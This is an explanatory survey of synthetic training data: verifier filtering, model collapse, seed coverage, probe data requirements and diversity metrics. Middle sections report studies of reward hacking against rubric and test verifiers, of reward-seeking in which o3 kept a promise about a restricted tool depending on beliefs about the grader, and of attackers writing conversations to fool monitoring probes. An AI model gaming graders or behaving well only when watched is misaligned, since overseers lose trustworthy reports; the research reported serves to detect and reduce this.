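Filtering removes outliers, which reduces the variance of the next estimate but also pulls it towards θ<sub>c</sub>. If the team has little real data, the first estimate is poor, and the reduction in variance can outweigh the added bias. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own filtered output. The final digits looked about as good as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images, whereas retraining without a filter severely degraded the output.

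In the long run, though, the estimate converges to θ<sub>c</sub> regardless of the real data. If the verifier is biased, the early gains level off and may reverse. Making the verifier stricter or more lenient by changing r affects only how quickly this happens, so it can't correct the bias.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved a related result about variety. Their example is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each prompt and lets the user choose one to enlarge. The chosen pictures have gone into a public dataset that later generators may be trained on.

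In the theory, a user sees K pictures and chooses picture x with a probability proportional to e<sup>r(x)</sup>, where r(x) is a reward that measures how much people like it. If K is very large, the next model's distribution is

p<sub>t+1</sub>(x) = p<sub>t</sub>(x)e<sup>r(x)</sup> / E[e<sup>r</sup>]

This is the selection formula with e<sup>r(x)</sup> in place of the acceptance rate. A small K limits the damage from any one round, because no picture can become more than K times as common. With Midjourney's four pictures, the limit is a factor of four.

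Ferbach and colleagues also proved a minimum improvement for each round:

E<sub>t+1</sub>[e<sup>r</sup>] ≥ E<sub>t</sub>[e<sup>r</sup>] + ((K − 1)/K) · Var<sub>t</sub>[e<sup>r</sup>] / e<sup>r\*</sup>

where r\* is the highest reward available. The guaranteed gain depends on the variance, so the process stops only when all outputs have the same reward. By then the model produces nothing below r\*. Outputs that tie for the highest reward survive in their original proportions, so in the programming example the recursive solutions would disappear but the common ones could stay as varied as before, provided the verifier liked them all equally.

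Adding real data in every round prevents this. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the model then stays within a bounded distance of the original distribution, although the reward still rises. If half the training data in each round of the programming example comes from the original 70/30 mix, the unusual share settles at about 19.7% instead of falling towards zero.

The theory assumes that each model learns its training distribution perfectly. When Ferbach and colleagues trained real models on small photographs, they found that repeated selection amplified the selector's biases.

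### Strict and relaxed tests for synthetic code

Programming is a practical area in which to study these ideas, because developers often keep a synthetic solution only if it passes every test, and a model may have written the tests too. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-V3 write problems, solutions and tests. They filtered the solutions in different ways and trained Command 7B, a language model from Cohere, on 70,000 of the remaining solutions each time. Every training set also included the same 70,000 public programming examples and a few examples unrelated to code.

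They compared three kinds of test. For "minimal" tests, the test writer was given only the problem. For "structured" tests, it was also given a solution and some earlier tests, and it targeted cases those tests had missed. For "contrastive" tests, it was given several solutions and had to write tests that at least one of them would fail. The table shows how each change affected the share of problems the trained model solved on its first attempt, usually averaged over six benchmarks.

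| Change to the training data | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Structured tests instead of minimal ones | +3 points |
| Contrastive tests instead of structured ones | +1 point |
| Two required tests instead of one | +3 points |
| Three or four required tests instead of two | Accuracy fell |
| Looser pass mark, or a judging model's opinion | +2 to 4 points |
| More hard problems and fewer easy ones | +6 points |
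| Correct instead of incorrect solutions to the same problems | +3 points |

Extra tests should catch more mistakes, but as the number of required tests grew, hard problems also disappeared from the training data faster than easy ones. This may explain the fall after two tests. Gureja and colleagues suggest that the tests were often faulty, and a hand inspection found substantial gaps and errors in them.

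An invented example shows how faulty tests can do this. Suppose every solution is correct and 30% of the problems are hard. Each model-written test is sound 95% of the time for an easy problem but only 75% of the time for a hard one, and an unsound test rejects the correct solution. If the errors are independent, the selection formula gives these results:

| Rule | Easy solutions kept | Hard solutions kept | Hard share of the kept data |
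|---|---|---|---|
| Pass one test | 95% | 75% | 25.3% |
| Pass all four tests | 81% | 32% | 14.3% |
| Pass at least three of four | 99% | 74% | 24.3% |

Accepting solutions that fail a single test restores most of the hard problems. It also lets in some wrong solutions, so the quality of the tests matters. When Gureja and colleagues lowered the pass mark from 100% to 70% of the tests, accuracy on one benchmark rose with structured and contrastive tests but fell with minimal ones. A solution may still be good if it fails one of several demanding tests, but it is probably wrong if it fails an easy one.

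They recommend "calibrated verification", which means using demanding tests without requiring a perfect score, and keeping several different correct solutions to each problem. Keeping varied solutions gave consistent gains. Using tests written by several models instead of one also improved results in C++ and Java, presumably because the models missed different cases.

The six-point gain from harder problems is the largest effect in the study and perhaps the most surprising, because that experiment accepted solutions that passed only 60% of their tests. The benefit of the hard problems apparently outweighed the harm from the added errors. But a language model rated the difficulty, so some of the "hard" problems may just have been long or badly described.

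The gain from correct solutions shows that verification is worth keeping, at least for code. The benefit of filtering seems to vary between pipelines, though. Gureja and colleagues cite work by Guha and colleagues that found no benefit from filtering solutions with model-written tests.

### When the model learns the verifier's mistakes

In the recursion example, everything the verifier keeps is correct, and the harm comes from what it leaves out. A verifier can also accept wrong answers, and a model trained on its verdicts can learn to produce more of them, which researchers call reward hacking. The two problems can need opposite remedies, because a more lenient verifier would recover lost variety but might also accept more wrong answers.

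Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured this in medicine and science in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions, and a verifier scored each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. The verifier was GPT-4o-mini in some runs, which is cheap and fairly weak, and GPT-OSS-120B in others, which is stronger and costs more. A panel of three frontier models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, rechecked the answers but was not used in training.

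At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the model had just started to satisfy according to its verifier. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Verifier used in training | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% in medicine, 76% in science | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
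| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% in both | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, the reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. In a typical error, the verifier gave credit for an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. The strong verifier made the same kinds of error in similar proportions, but about one-seventh as many. Because an error counted only if the whole panel agreed on it, the true rates may be higher. The panel can be wrong too, although its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

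Even the strong verifier could not make up for a bad rubric. Gupta and Joshi report that judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less factually accurate, relevant and concise.

### What the training record can't reveal

A rising reward is compatible with falling accuracy. Let p be the share of answers the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so that the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). If p rises from 60% to 80% while q rises from 10% to 40%, the reward looks much better, but correct answers fall from 54% to 48%. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give the general condition. While the reward is rising, correctness falls whenever

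p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt

The left side is the correctness lost as wrong answers make up a larger share of the accepted answers, and the right side is the correctness gained from a higher acceptance rate.

Moya and colleagues also proved that nobody can tell from the training record alone whether the verifier has accepted wrong answers. The verifier gives an accepted answer the same reward whether it is right or wrong, so the record would look the same if all the accepted answers were correct. Logging more detail does not help. Detecting the errors requires auditing a sample of accepted answers using information the verifier doesn't have. In a language-model experiment where reward rose while correctness fell, a correction based on such audits reversed the fall.

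The proofs assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, so they do not cover the loss of variety in the recursion example. Auditing only the accepted answers would not reveal that loss, because they would all be correct, so a team would also need to audit a sample of the rejected answers.

### Which errors spread

Gupta and Joshi conclude that random verifier errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger may ruin it. In an arithmetic experiment they describe, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the verifier wrongly rewarded answers containing the keyword "python". The model did not exploit a similar flaw that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how often the model produced the trigger at the start, multiplied by the trigger's reward advantage, the same product as in the *Beam* formula.

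Li and colleagues found that the effect of a verifier's error also depends on how many tasks share it. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. Training cut this to 2.5% when the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem. When it was the same for all 64, the average after training was 16.0%, although the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%.

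The difference arises because the problems share the model's parameters. If a wrong answer is rewarded on one problem and penalized on 63, training mostly discourages it. Two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart. The training step size also affected whether errors ended up above or below their starting level, but the result suggests that a team repairing a verifier should begin with mistakes that the model repeats across many tasks.

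Errors that a verifier accepts can also pass from one model to another through synthetic data. In another study covered by Gupta and Joshi, six models learned from worked solutions, only 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of later reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Filtering the solutions by real success instead of the verifier's reward prevented this.

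### Few of these studies change the test inputs

Selection that removes some kinds of cases should make a model more brittle, but most of the studies give only indirect evidence of this because they test on familiar inputs or measure something other than robustness.

| Study | How it tested the result | Evidence about distribution shift |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Inputs from the training distribution | None |
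| Yi and colleagues | Recovery of the original data or coefficients | None |
| Ferbach and colleagues | Reward and variety of outputs | Implied by the loss of variety |
| Gureja and colleagues | Six outside programming benchmarks | Partial |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Held-out prompts, plus an outside medical benchmark | Partial |
| Moya and colleagues | Correctness with the prompt distribution fixed | None |
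| Li and colleagues | The same 64 multiplication problems | None |

On HealthBench, the outside medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak verifier reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the strong verifier kept improving. However, according to the panel, the weakly verified model had also stopped improving on held-out prompts from its own training sources. The decline on HealthBench therefore shows that the model got worse, but not that distribution shift was the cause.

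The programming benchmarks raise a similar difficulty. They contain no problems from the synthetic pipeline, so the gains could reflect better general programming ability rather than better robustness. A more direct experiment would filter one generator's correct solutions with an even-handed verifier and with a selective one, train a separate model on an equal amount of data from each set, and test both on common and unusual code.

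### Varied training can spread reward-seeking

Training on more varied tasks is the natural remedy if selection narrows the data, but in reinforcement learning it may encourage a different kind of brittleness, in which the model behaves well only where it predicts that the grader will reward it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader will reward. This differs from reward hacking. A model can reward hack by repeating a learned trick without relying on any beliefs about the grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well while the grader rewards good behaviour.

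To measure it, they trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of Python code and the user or developer preferred another. The other copy read the reverse. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies used a given style:

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers it − rate when the grader prefers the alternative

The other authority's preference is always the opposite of the grader's, so a positive gap means that the model favors the grader. Højmark and colleagues applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The gap tended to grow during training, while preferences between the other authorities stayed close to zero. As a check, they tested an open model that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to hack rewards. Its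 gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

They also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't finish without it. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded had a much larger effect on whether it kept its promise in the late version of o3 than in the early version. This directly measures behaviour under a kind of distribution shift, in which the task stays the same but the model's beliefs about the grader change.

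The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

The link with variety comes from theory. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. If a model gets 1,000 updates on a single task, a trick that works only on that task can earn a reward in all 1,000. If the updates are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each such trick has only 10 chances, while working out what the grader wants can earn a reward in every update. In a simple model called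 *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate if the training was varied enough.

Højmark's team did not vary how diverse the training was, so their results do not test this prediction. The prediction also applies to reinforcement learning, and not directly to supervised fine-tuning such as the Sokoban training with varied instructions. A team that varies its reinforcement-learning tasks could run the grader-gap test on training checkpoints before relying on good behaviour that the model may show only when it expects to be graded.

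## Which kinds of cases the seeds cover

A verifier can only choose among the cases that the generator writes, and these depend largely on the seeds. Suppose a team has n seeds and generates equally often from each. The chance that a new example belongs to kind k is

P(k) = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> g(k | s<sub>i</sub>)

where g(k | s<sub>i</sub>) is the chance that the generator writes an example of kind k when it starts from seed s<sub>i</sub>. The size of the dataset does not appear in the formula. If all 20 seeds are plain refund requests, and the generator turns one into a forwarded email chain once in 50,000 tries, the team can expect 0.2 chains in 10,000 tickets and 2 in 100,000. If it replaces one of the seeds with a real forwarded chain, and the generator keeps to the form of its seed, it can expect about 500 in 10,000.

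*RXSynth* (2026), which describes a corpus of synthetic Java bugs, reaches the same conclusion about code. Generating more programs from the same seeds can combine existing patterns in new ways but can't by itself add program structures the seeds lack. The paper recommends collecting real seeds from under-represented projects, method sizes and programming interfaces before generating more from the existing ones.

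### How many examples a probe needs

A missing kind does less harm if training on other kinds prepares the model for it. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how far this happens with activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal states. Developers use them as cheap monitors of live conversations. Checkervarty trained probes, mainly on Gemma-3-27B, to detect three concepts:

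- high-stakes situations, tested on chatbot conversations, medical records, doctor-patient dialogues and software agents' tool calls
- replies that could harm a person, tested on four kinds of conversation, such as advice on everyday dilemmas
- replies that follow the user's instruction, tested on six kinds of failure, such as refusing a harmless question, contradicting a supplied document or answering the previous question again.

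This makes fourteen test distributions, with 6,462 conversations in all. Four language models wrote the training data, and each probe learned from 10 to 590 examples. The score was AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Checkervarty fitted a curve to the scores:

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)<sup>−c</sup>)

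Here n is the number of training examples, L the starting score, U the level the curve approaches and c its steepness. When n equals m, the score is halfway from L to U, so m is called the half-gain size. The median m was 22 examples for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and 164 for instruction following. Cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered scores by at most 0.055 for the first two kinds of probe, but by between 0.08 and 0.21 for instruction probes.

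The choice of generator, probed model and prompt together explained under 10% of the variation in half-gain size, while the concept and test distribution explained 42–45%. About half of the variation remained unexplained, and some of that was noise from the choice of training examples.

The prompt did affect how well the probes performed, and describing the kinds of failure needed worked better than asking for variety. One prompt for instruction data asked the generator to vary the types of instruction widely, and probes trained on 590 of the resulting examples averaged only 0.71. When the prompt described the six kinds of failure, the average rose to 0.84.

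### When one kind can stand in for another

Instruction probes might need more data simply because there are six kinds of failure to learn. To check, Checkervarty tagged every training example with the test distribution it was meant for, then trained probes on one kind alone, on the whole mixture and on the mixture without that kind. Three statistics compare the results:

- R is the half-gain size of the mixture divided by that of the kind alone. It is about 1 if other kinds are just as useful, and about equal to the number of kinds if they are useless.
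- G is the AUROC gained by training on all the other kinds, as a fraction of the gain from the whole mixture.
- T is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on examples of the others from the same dataset.

Checkervarty also repeated the experiment with real examples. The table gives medians, so R is not exactly the ratio of the two columns before it.

| Concept | Training data | Half-gain size, one kind | Half-gain size, mixture | R | G | T |
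|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | Synthetic | 7 | 8 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| High-stakes | Real | 12 | 16 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Harmful | Synthetic | 7 | 18 | 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Harmful | Real | 9 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Instruction | Synthetic | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Instruction | Real | 17 | 75 | 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Under every concept, a probe needed about 7 to 11 synthetic examples of a given kind, so individual kinds of instruction failure were not much harder to learn than kinds under the other concepts. But learning one kind of instruction failure helped the probe little with the others. Checkervarty estimates that this lack of transfer accounts for 79% of the gap in half-gain size between instruction following and the other two concepts with synthetic data, and 66% with real data.

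This seems plausible, because a mistake could kill somebody in either a medical emergency or a tornado warning. A needless refusal and an answer copied from the previous turn have much less in common, and a probe can spot the refusal from its stock phrases. Transfer can also work in only one direction. A probe trained on real refusals did little better than chance on every other kind of instruction failure, but a probe trained on all the other kinds achieved 85% of the usual gain on refusals.

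For high-stakes situations, a team could therefore leave out one kind of example and lose almost nothing, but for instruction following it needs examples of every kind. Measuring how similar the kinds are would not have shown this difference, because the direction that separates positive from negative examples in Gemma's internal states varied between kinds by about the same amount for all three concepts.

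More examples also can't make up for a generator that writes a kind of case badly. Probes reached 0.99 or 1.00 on every concept with real examples of the right kind, but instruction probes levelled off at 0.84 with synthetic ones.

The ranking of concepts is based on only three concepts, and about a third of the fitted curves gave very uncertain half-gain sizes. The broad difference between instruction following and the rest is better supported, because it appeared with all four generators and on three other probed models.

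### Simulated tools and unfamiliar sources

In a larger study, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) found good transfer with one kind of simulation but not with a change of source. They built a probe to detect people using Beam, a language model from Reflection AI, for cyberattacks. They chose seeds to cover the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK and HackTricks, two public catalogues of attack methods, and attached a description of a computer environment to each seed. An automated attacker then tried to get an agent to carry out the seed's objective. Sometimes the agent's commands ran in a real, isolated environment, and sometimes a language model made up the results.

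Made-up results were nearly as good for training. On conversations where the tools had really run, a probe trained on simulated results scored 0.012 lower than one trained on real results, a difference small enough to be chance. (The score is a version of AUROC that counts only false-alarm rates up to 10%.)

The source of the conversations mattered much more. Alfano and colleagues compared a probe trained only on their synthetic conversations with one trained on a similar amount of data that also included deployment data and conversations from two outside vendors.

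| Training data | Labelled passages | Score on synthetic conversations | Score on deployment and vendor conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 325,469 | 0.937 | 0.698 |
| Synthetic, deployment and vendor | 316,228 | 0.930 | 0.836 |

Adding the other sources raised the score on those sources by 0.138 and lowered it by 0.007 on the synthetic conversations. Two other probe designs also improved, by 0.127 and 0.088. The combined training set was slightly smaller, so the gain can't have come from more data. But the new data differed from the synthetic data in several ways at once, and the test conversations came from the same sources as the additions, so the result doesn't show how the probe would do on a source that was new to both training sets. Other experiments that add varied data to safety training have had mixed results.

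Even after training on all the sources, the probe caught 92.1% of harmful synthetic conversations at a strict alarm threshold but only 72.7% of harmful deployment ones.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) offers some evidence that synthetic data alone can provide breadth. Each synthetic dataset added to the training mixture for its detector of unfamiliar inputs brought the detector's false-alarm rate closer to that of an ideal model.

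### Seeds from plans and from documents

A team can plan its coverage by listing the ways cases vary. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026) has a model make the list. For a dataset of stories about cats, the model might propose the type of cat, the story's format and the intended audience, then divide each into a tree of narrower categories. Finer categories give more control, but the model can miss something each time it divides a category. If it omits shorthair cats, the plan won't include stories about them.

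*CircuitSynth* (2026) points out that trees also handle overlapping categories badly. A support ticket can be a forwarded chain and also contain a pasted error log, but a plan that puts each ticket on one branch may never produce a ticket with both.

Once the plan exists, software can carry it out with ordinary random sampling. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes software that draws each example's attributes, such as difficulty, language or type of dirty data, before calling the generator. This takes less compute and gives a more predictable mix than letting a language model choose the attributes.

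A team can instead take its seeds from existing documents. *SynthesizRR* (Divekar and Durrett, 2024) started with 50 or 100 labelled examples per class and searched a large collection for documents similar to each one. Llama 2 then rewrote each document as a new example with the intended label. To write product reviews, for instance, Llama 2 worked from product descriptions. The resulting 8,000 reviews mentioned 2,718 different organisations, compared with 480 in reviews written without documents and 3,943 in real ones.

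Across six classification tasks, a small model trained on the document-based data averaged 81.4% accuracy on human-written test examples. One trained on data that Llama 2 wrote from 32 examples in its prompt averaged 80.1%, and one trained directly on the original labelled examples averaged 80.3%. Prompting with examples therefore gave no improvement over training on the original examples, while using documents improved accuracy by about one point. Training on the full human-written datasets gave 89.4%. These models are old, and a current generator might do better with or without documents.

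How much the documents' relevance mattered depended on the task. When Divekar and Durrett replaced the retrieved articles with random ones from the same collection, accuracy at sorting news into four topics fell from 85.4% to 35.6%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. It fell even though the random articles mentioned a slightly wider range of people and places. A generator that has to write a sports story from an article about interest rates will probably produce something that teaches little about sports. Accuracy at detecting political bias stayed at 78.8%, presumably because a generator can add bias to an article on almost any subject.

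For product reviews, choosing the dataset whose labels checked out more often would have meant choosing the worse one for training. A classifier trained on real data agreed with the intended category for 88.1% of reviews written without documents and 72.1% of reviews written from documents, yet the reviews written from documents trained the better model (72.4% accuracy against 68.6%). The reviews with the clearest labels were the easiest to learn and included fewer ambiguous cases.

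### More voices or more sentences?

With speech data, researchers can vary one aspect of coverage while holding the other fixed. In *Enhancing Low-Resource ASR through Versatile TTS*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a recogniser for Min Nan, a group of Chinese dialects, on 200 hours of real speech, and it got 55.4% of characters wrong. Adding 200 hours of synthetic speech, with 200,000 sentences and a different voice for each, cut the error to 30.0%.

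They then reduced the number of voices or the number of different sentences, keeping the amount of synthetic speech the same.

| Number used | Error when only the voices were reduced | Error when only the sentences were reduced |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 50,000 | 28.0% | 30.4% |
| 10,000 | 28.0% | 38.6% |
| 1,000 | 27.8% | 55.1% |
| 100 | 28.1% | |
| 50 | 29.6% | |
| 1 | 39.2% | |

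Synthetic speech in 50 voices worked as well as speech in 200,000, but it was nearly useless with only 1,000 sentences. A single voice reading all the sentences even did better than the full range of voices reading 5,000 of them, which gave an error of 48.9%. Apparently one voice can stand in for many others, as one high-stakes situation can for another, but the data has to cover a wide range of sentences, just as it has to cover the different kinds of instruction failure.

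The results are a little noisy, since 5 voices did better than 10 (32.8% against 36.6%). The real recordings also exposed the recogniser to many speakers, so a team with no real speech might need more synthetic voices.

### Seeds from a model's mistakes

A team can look for the cases its model gets wrong and generate more like them, instead of listing kinds of cases in advance. Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had early success with this approach in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*. They trained a generator on questions that people had written to fool earlier models, along with 10,000 ordinary questions from SQuAD, a dataset about Wikipedia passages. The generator produced hundreds of thousands of new questions.

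Bartolo and colleagues then had six existing models check the answers. They kept a question if at least five models gave the intended answer. If fewer did but at least two agreed with each other, they changed the answer to the one those models gave. Keeping only the questions that all six models answered correctly would have removed many of the hard ones. On questions people had written to fool BERT, models trained on the relabelled data scored 57.6 for overlap with the correct answer, compared with 54.6 for models trained on the more strictly filtered data.

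For the final test, paid workers tried to fool one of four models, assigned at random, and earned a bonus for each genuine mistake.

| Training data | Questions that fooled the model |
|---|---|
| SQuAD | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and human-written adversarial questions | 17.6% |
| The same, plus 314,811 synthetic questions on SQuAD passages | 8.8% |
| The same, plus 1.5 million synthetic questions on other passages | 12.3% |

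The synthetic questions also improved results on nine of twelve outside question-answering datasets, so the model had learned more than how to resist one kind of trick. Adding new passages improved results slightly further on some of those datasets but made the model easier to fool.

The closest recent counterpart is Checkervarty's experiment in which language models attacked the probes. Over ten rounds, an attacker wrote conversations intended to make a probe misjudge them, a second model labelled them, and Checkervarty retrained the probe on the successful attacks. Instruction probes improved by 0.12 when the attacker had a description of the kinds of test conversation, but by only about 0.04 when it did not. Averaged over attackers, no series of attacks beat the best dataset written directly from a list of kinds, so the attacks did not replace knowing which kinds of conversation the probe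 would face.

Training data built from a model's mistakes can teach it a new shortcut. If a classifier misses refund requests in forwarded email chains, and the team adds only forwarded chains that ask for refunds, the classifier may learn that every forwarded chain is a refund request. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) tries to prevent this by generating four kinds of variation on each failure. One kind should leave the answer unchanged, another should change it, and the other two test borderline cases and robustness.

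In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that training Llama-3-8B on its own accumulated synthetic maths problems improved several skills it already had, such as handling money, but worsened weak ones, such as algebra. This is a reason to target weaknesses deliberately. Their method estimates which skills a model lacks from its pattern of errors, generates problems that need those skills, and selects problems near the limit of the model's knowledge. It raised Qwen-3-4B's average on four reasoning benchmarks from 71.1% to 72.9%, compared with 71.5% for a standard method of generating problems. The gain is small, and the benchmarks provide little evidence about performance under distribution shift.

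Other methods differ mainly in how they find and use the failures. *S³-R1* (2026) takes the 10,000 questions on which a model does worst or is least consistent, generates new questions from them, and keeps the new ones of intermediate difficulty. *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) found that the generator's ability affected coverage. GPT-4o identified several reasons for a mistake and wrote questions about each, while Qwen2-VL often repeated the same question.

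A team that already knows which kinds of cases are rare may not need to search for failures. The original data in the vulnerability experiment from *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* had only 21 examples of passwords and keys written directly into code. Synthetic examples raised accuracy on that flaw from 0.60 to 0.83. They added little for code injection, where accuracy was already 0.96.

### A coverage test before deployment

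Checkervarty's transfer statistic, T, gives a team a way to plan its dataset before it has any deployment data:

1. List the K kinds of case that the model should handle.
2. Generate a small batch of each, with positive and negative examples, and tag every example with its kind.
3. Train a classifier on one kind and measure its AUROC on each of the others. Repeat for every kind.
4. Average the results to get T, and estimate how much more data the mixture needs than a single kind does:

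R̂ = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

The formula makes R̂ linear in T. If T is 1, any kind can replace any other and R̂ is 1. If T is 0.5, which is chance, no kind helps with another and R̂ is K.

Suppose a team lists five kinds of support ticket and finds that a classifier reaches half its gain with 10 examples of one kind. If T is 0.9, R̂ is 1.8 and the mixture needs about 18 examples to reach the same point. If T is 0.6, the mixture needs about 42. The team should then generate several times that number, because these examples give only half the gain. The kinds that most need seeds of their own are those on which classifiers trained on the other kinds did worst in step 3.

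The estimate is rough. It was within a factor of two of the measured R for twelve of the fourteen test distributions with real examples, but for only eight of thirteen with synthetic ones. For conversations in which the reply answers an earlier question again, the estimate was 3.1 and the measured value was 32. Synthetic data tends to make the test too optimistic because generated examples of different kinds resemble one another more than real ones do. For instruction following, T was 0.80 on synthetic examples and 0.59 on real ones.

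Checkervarty also used a small set of real conversations to decide when to stop training each probe, so a team with no real data might get less reliable values. The list of kinds came from the test distributions. A team writing its own list could leave out forwarded email chains, get a T of 0.98 on everything else and conclude that a few dozen examples were enough. Asking the people who currently answer the tickets to check the list would be an easy precaution.

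## Diversity of generated examples and the cost of quality filtering

A dataset can be repetitive even when its seeds cover every kind of case, because a generator that starts each call afresh has no record of what it wrote before. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, asked GPT-5-mini for five exam questions in biology and computer science, cleared the conversation, and repeated this 200 times. They found that 34% of the questions in the last 50 batches were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50 batches. The figure was 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging.

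Generating more from the same seed brings diminishing returns. Suppose that a generator asked for refund requests writes about a late parcel 60% of the time, a faulty item 30%, a wrong size 9% and a double charge 1%. If p<sub>i</sub> is the chance of reason i, the expected number of different reasons in n tickets is

Σ<sub>i</sub> [1 − (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n</sup>]

This comes to 2.7 for 10 tickets and 3.6 for 100, so ten times as many tickets add about one reason.

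Training a model to follow instructions seems to make it more repetitive. *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) compared posts that two versions of Llama-3.1-70B wrote for 20 Newsgroups, a collection of internet discussions on 20 topics. Each version saw three examples and chose the topic of each post itself. In 500 posts, the instruction-tuned version covered 14 topics. The base model, which had not had that training, covered 19, even though its temperature (the setting that controls randomness) was lower.

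### Measuring diversity

One of the simplest measures of diversity is distinct-n, the number of different n-word sequences in a dataset divided by the total number of n-word sequences. Other measures use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They average the similarity between every pair of examples, and a lower average means more diversity.

DCScore, from Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, turns these similarities into a count of effectively different examples:

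DCScore = Σ<sub>i</sub> exp(K<sub>ii</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(K<sub>ij</sub>/τ)

Here K<sub>ij</sub> is the similarity between examples i and j, and τ controls how finely the score distinguishes between examples. Each term is the probability that a classifier using only these similarities would match example i to itself. The score is 1 if all n examples are identical and approaches n if they are all very different.

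Two pairs of product ideas show how the measures can give conflicting results. Lingo and Chhajer use the first pair as an example of a repeat that word matching would miss. The second pair and both similarity values are invented.

| Pair | Distinct-1 | Similarity | DCScore with τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "smart water bottle", "intelligent hydration vessel" | 6/6 = 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.24 |
| "smart water bottle", "smart water meter" | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.99 |

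The pair describing the same product twice is more diverse by word count, but it contains little more than one idea by DCScore. The scores also depend on τ. With τ = 1, they would be 1.02 and 1.24, and neither pair would look diverse.

When three people ranked datasets by diversity, DCScore's rankings correlated with theirs at 0.79 to 0.90. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues also generated datasets at different temperatures and checked whether each measure rose with temperature. DCScore did, with correlations above 0.97, but so did distinct-n. Raising the temperature changes both wording and content, so this test can't show which measure would detect examples that repeat the same content in different words.

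Embedding-based measures can also count superficial differences as diversity. When Zhu, Asawa and colleagues told GPT-4o to write maths problems as various personas, the average embedding similarity fell from 0.427 to 0.308, slightly below the base model's 0.313. Most of the difference was in the story around each problem rather than the mathematics.

A language model can instead judge which examples belong together. Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024), in *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data*, had a model draw up criteria for a dataset and then use them to sort ten random examples at a time into clusters. They repeated the sorting N = 5,000 times and calculated

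D = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> C<sub>i</sub>/S<sub>i</sub>

where C<sub>i</sub> is the number of clusters in round i and S<sub>i</sub> the number of examples per cluster. Ten unrelated examples score 10, and five clusters of two score 2.5. This measure generally gave higher scores to text generated from 300,000 Wikipedia topics than to text from 100,000. K-means, a standard method of clustering embeddings, ranked them the other way round.

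But a sample of ten is too small to reveal repetition spread across a large dataset. If a dataset of a million tickets consisted of 1,000 different tickets copied 1,000 times each, about 96% of samples of ten would contain no repeats. The dataset would therefore score about 9.9 out of 10, even if the model sorted every sample perfectly.

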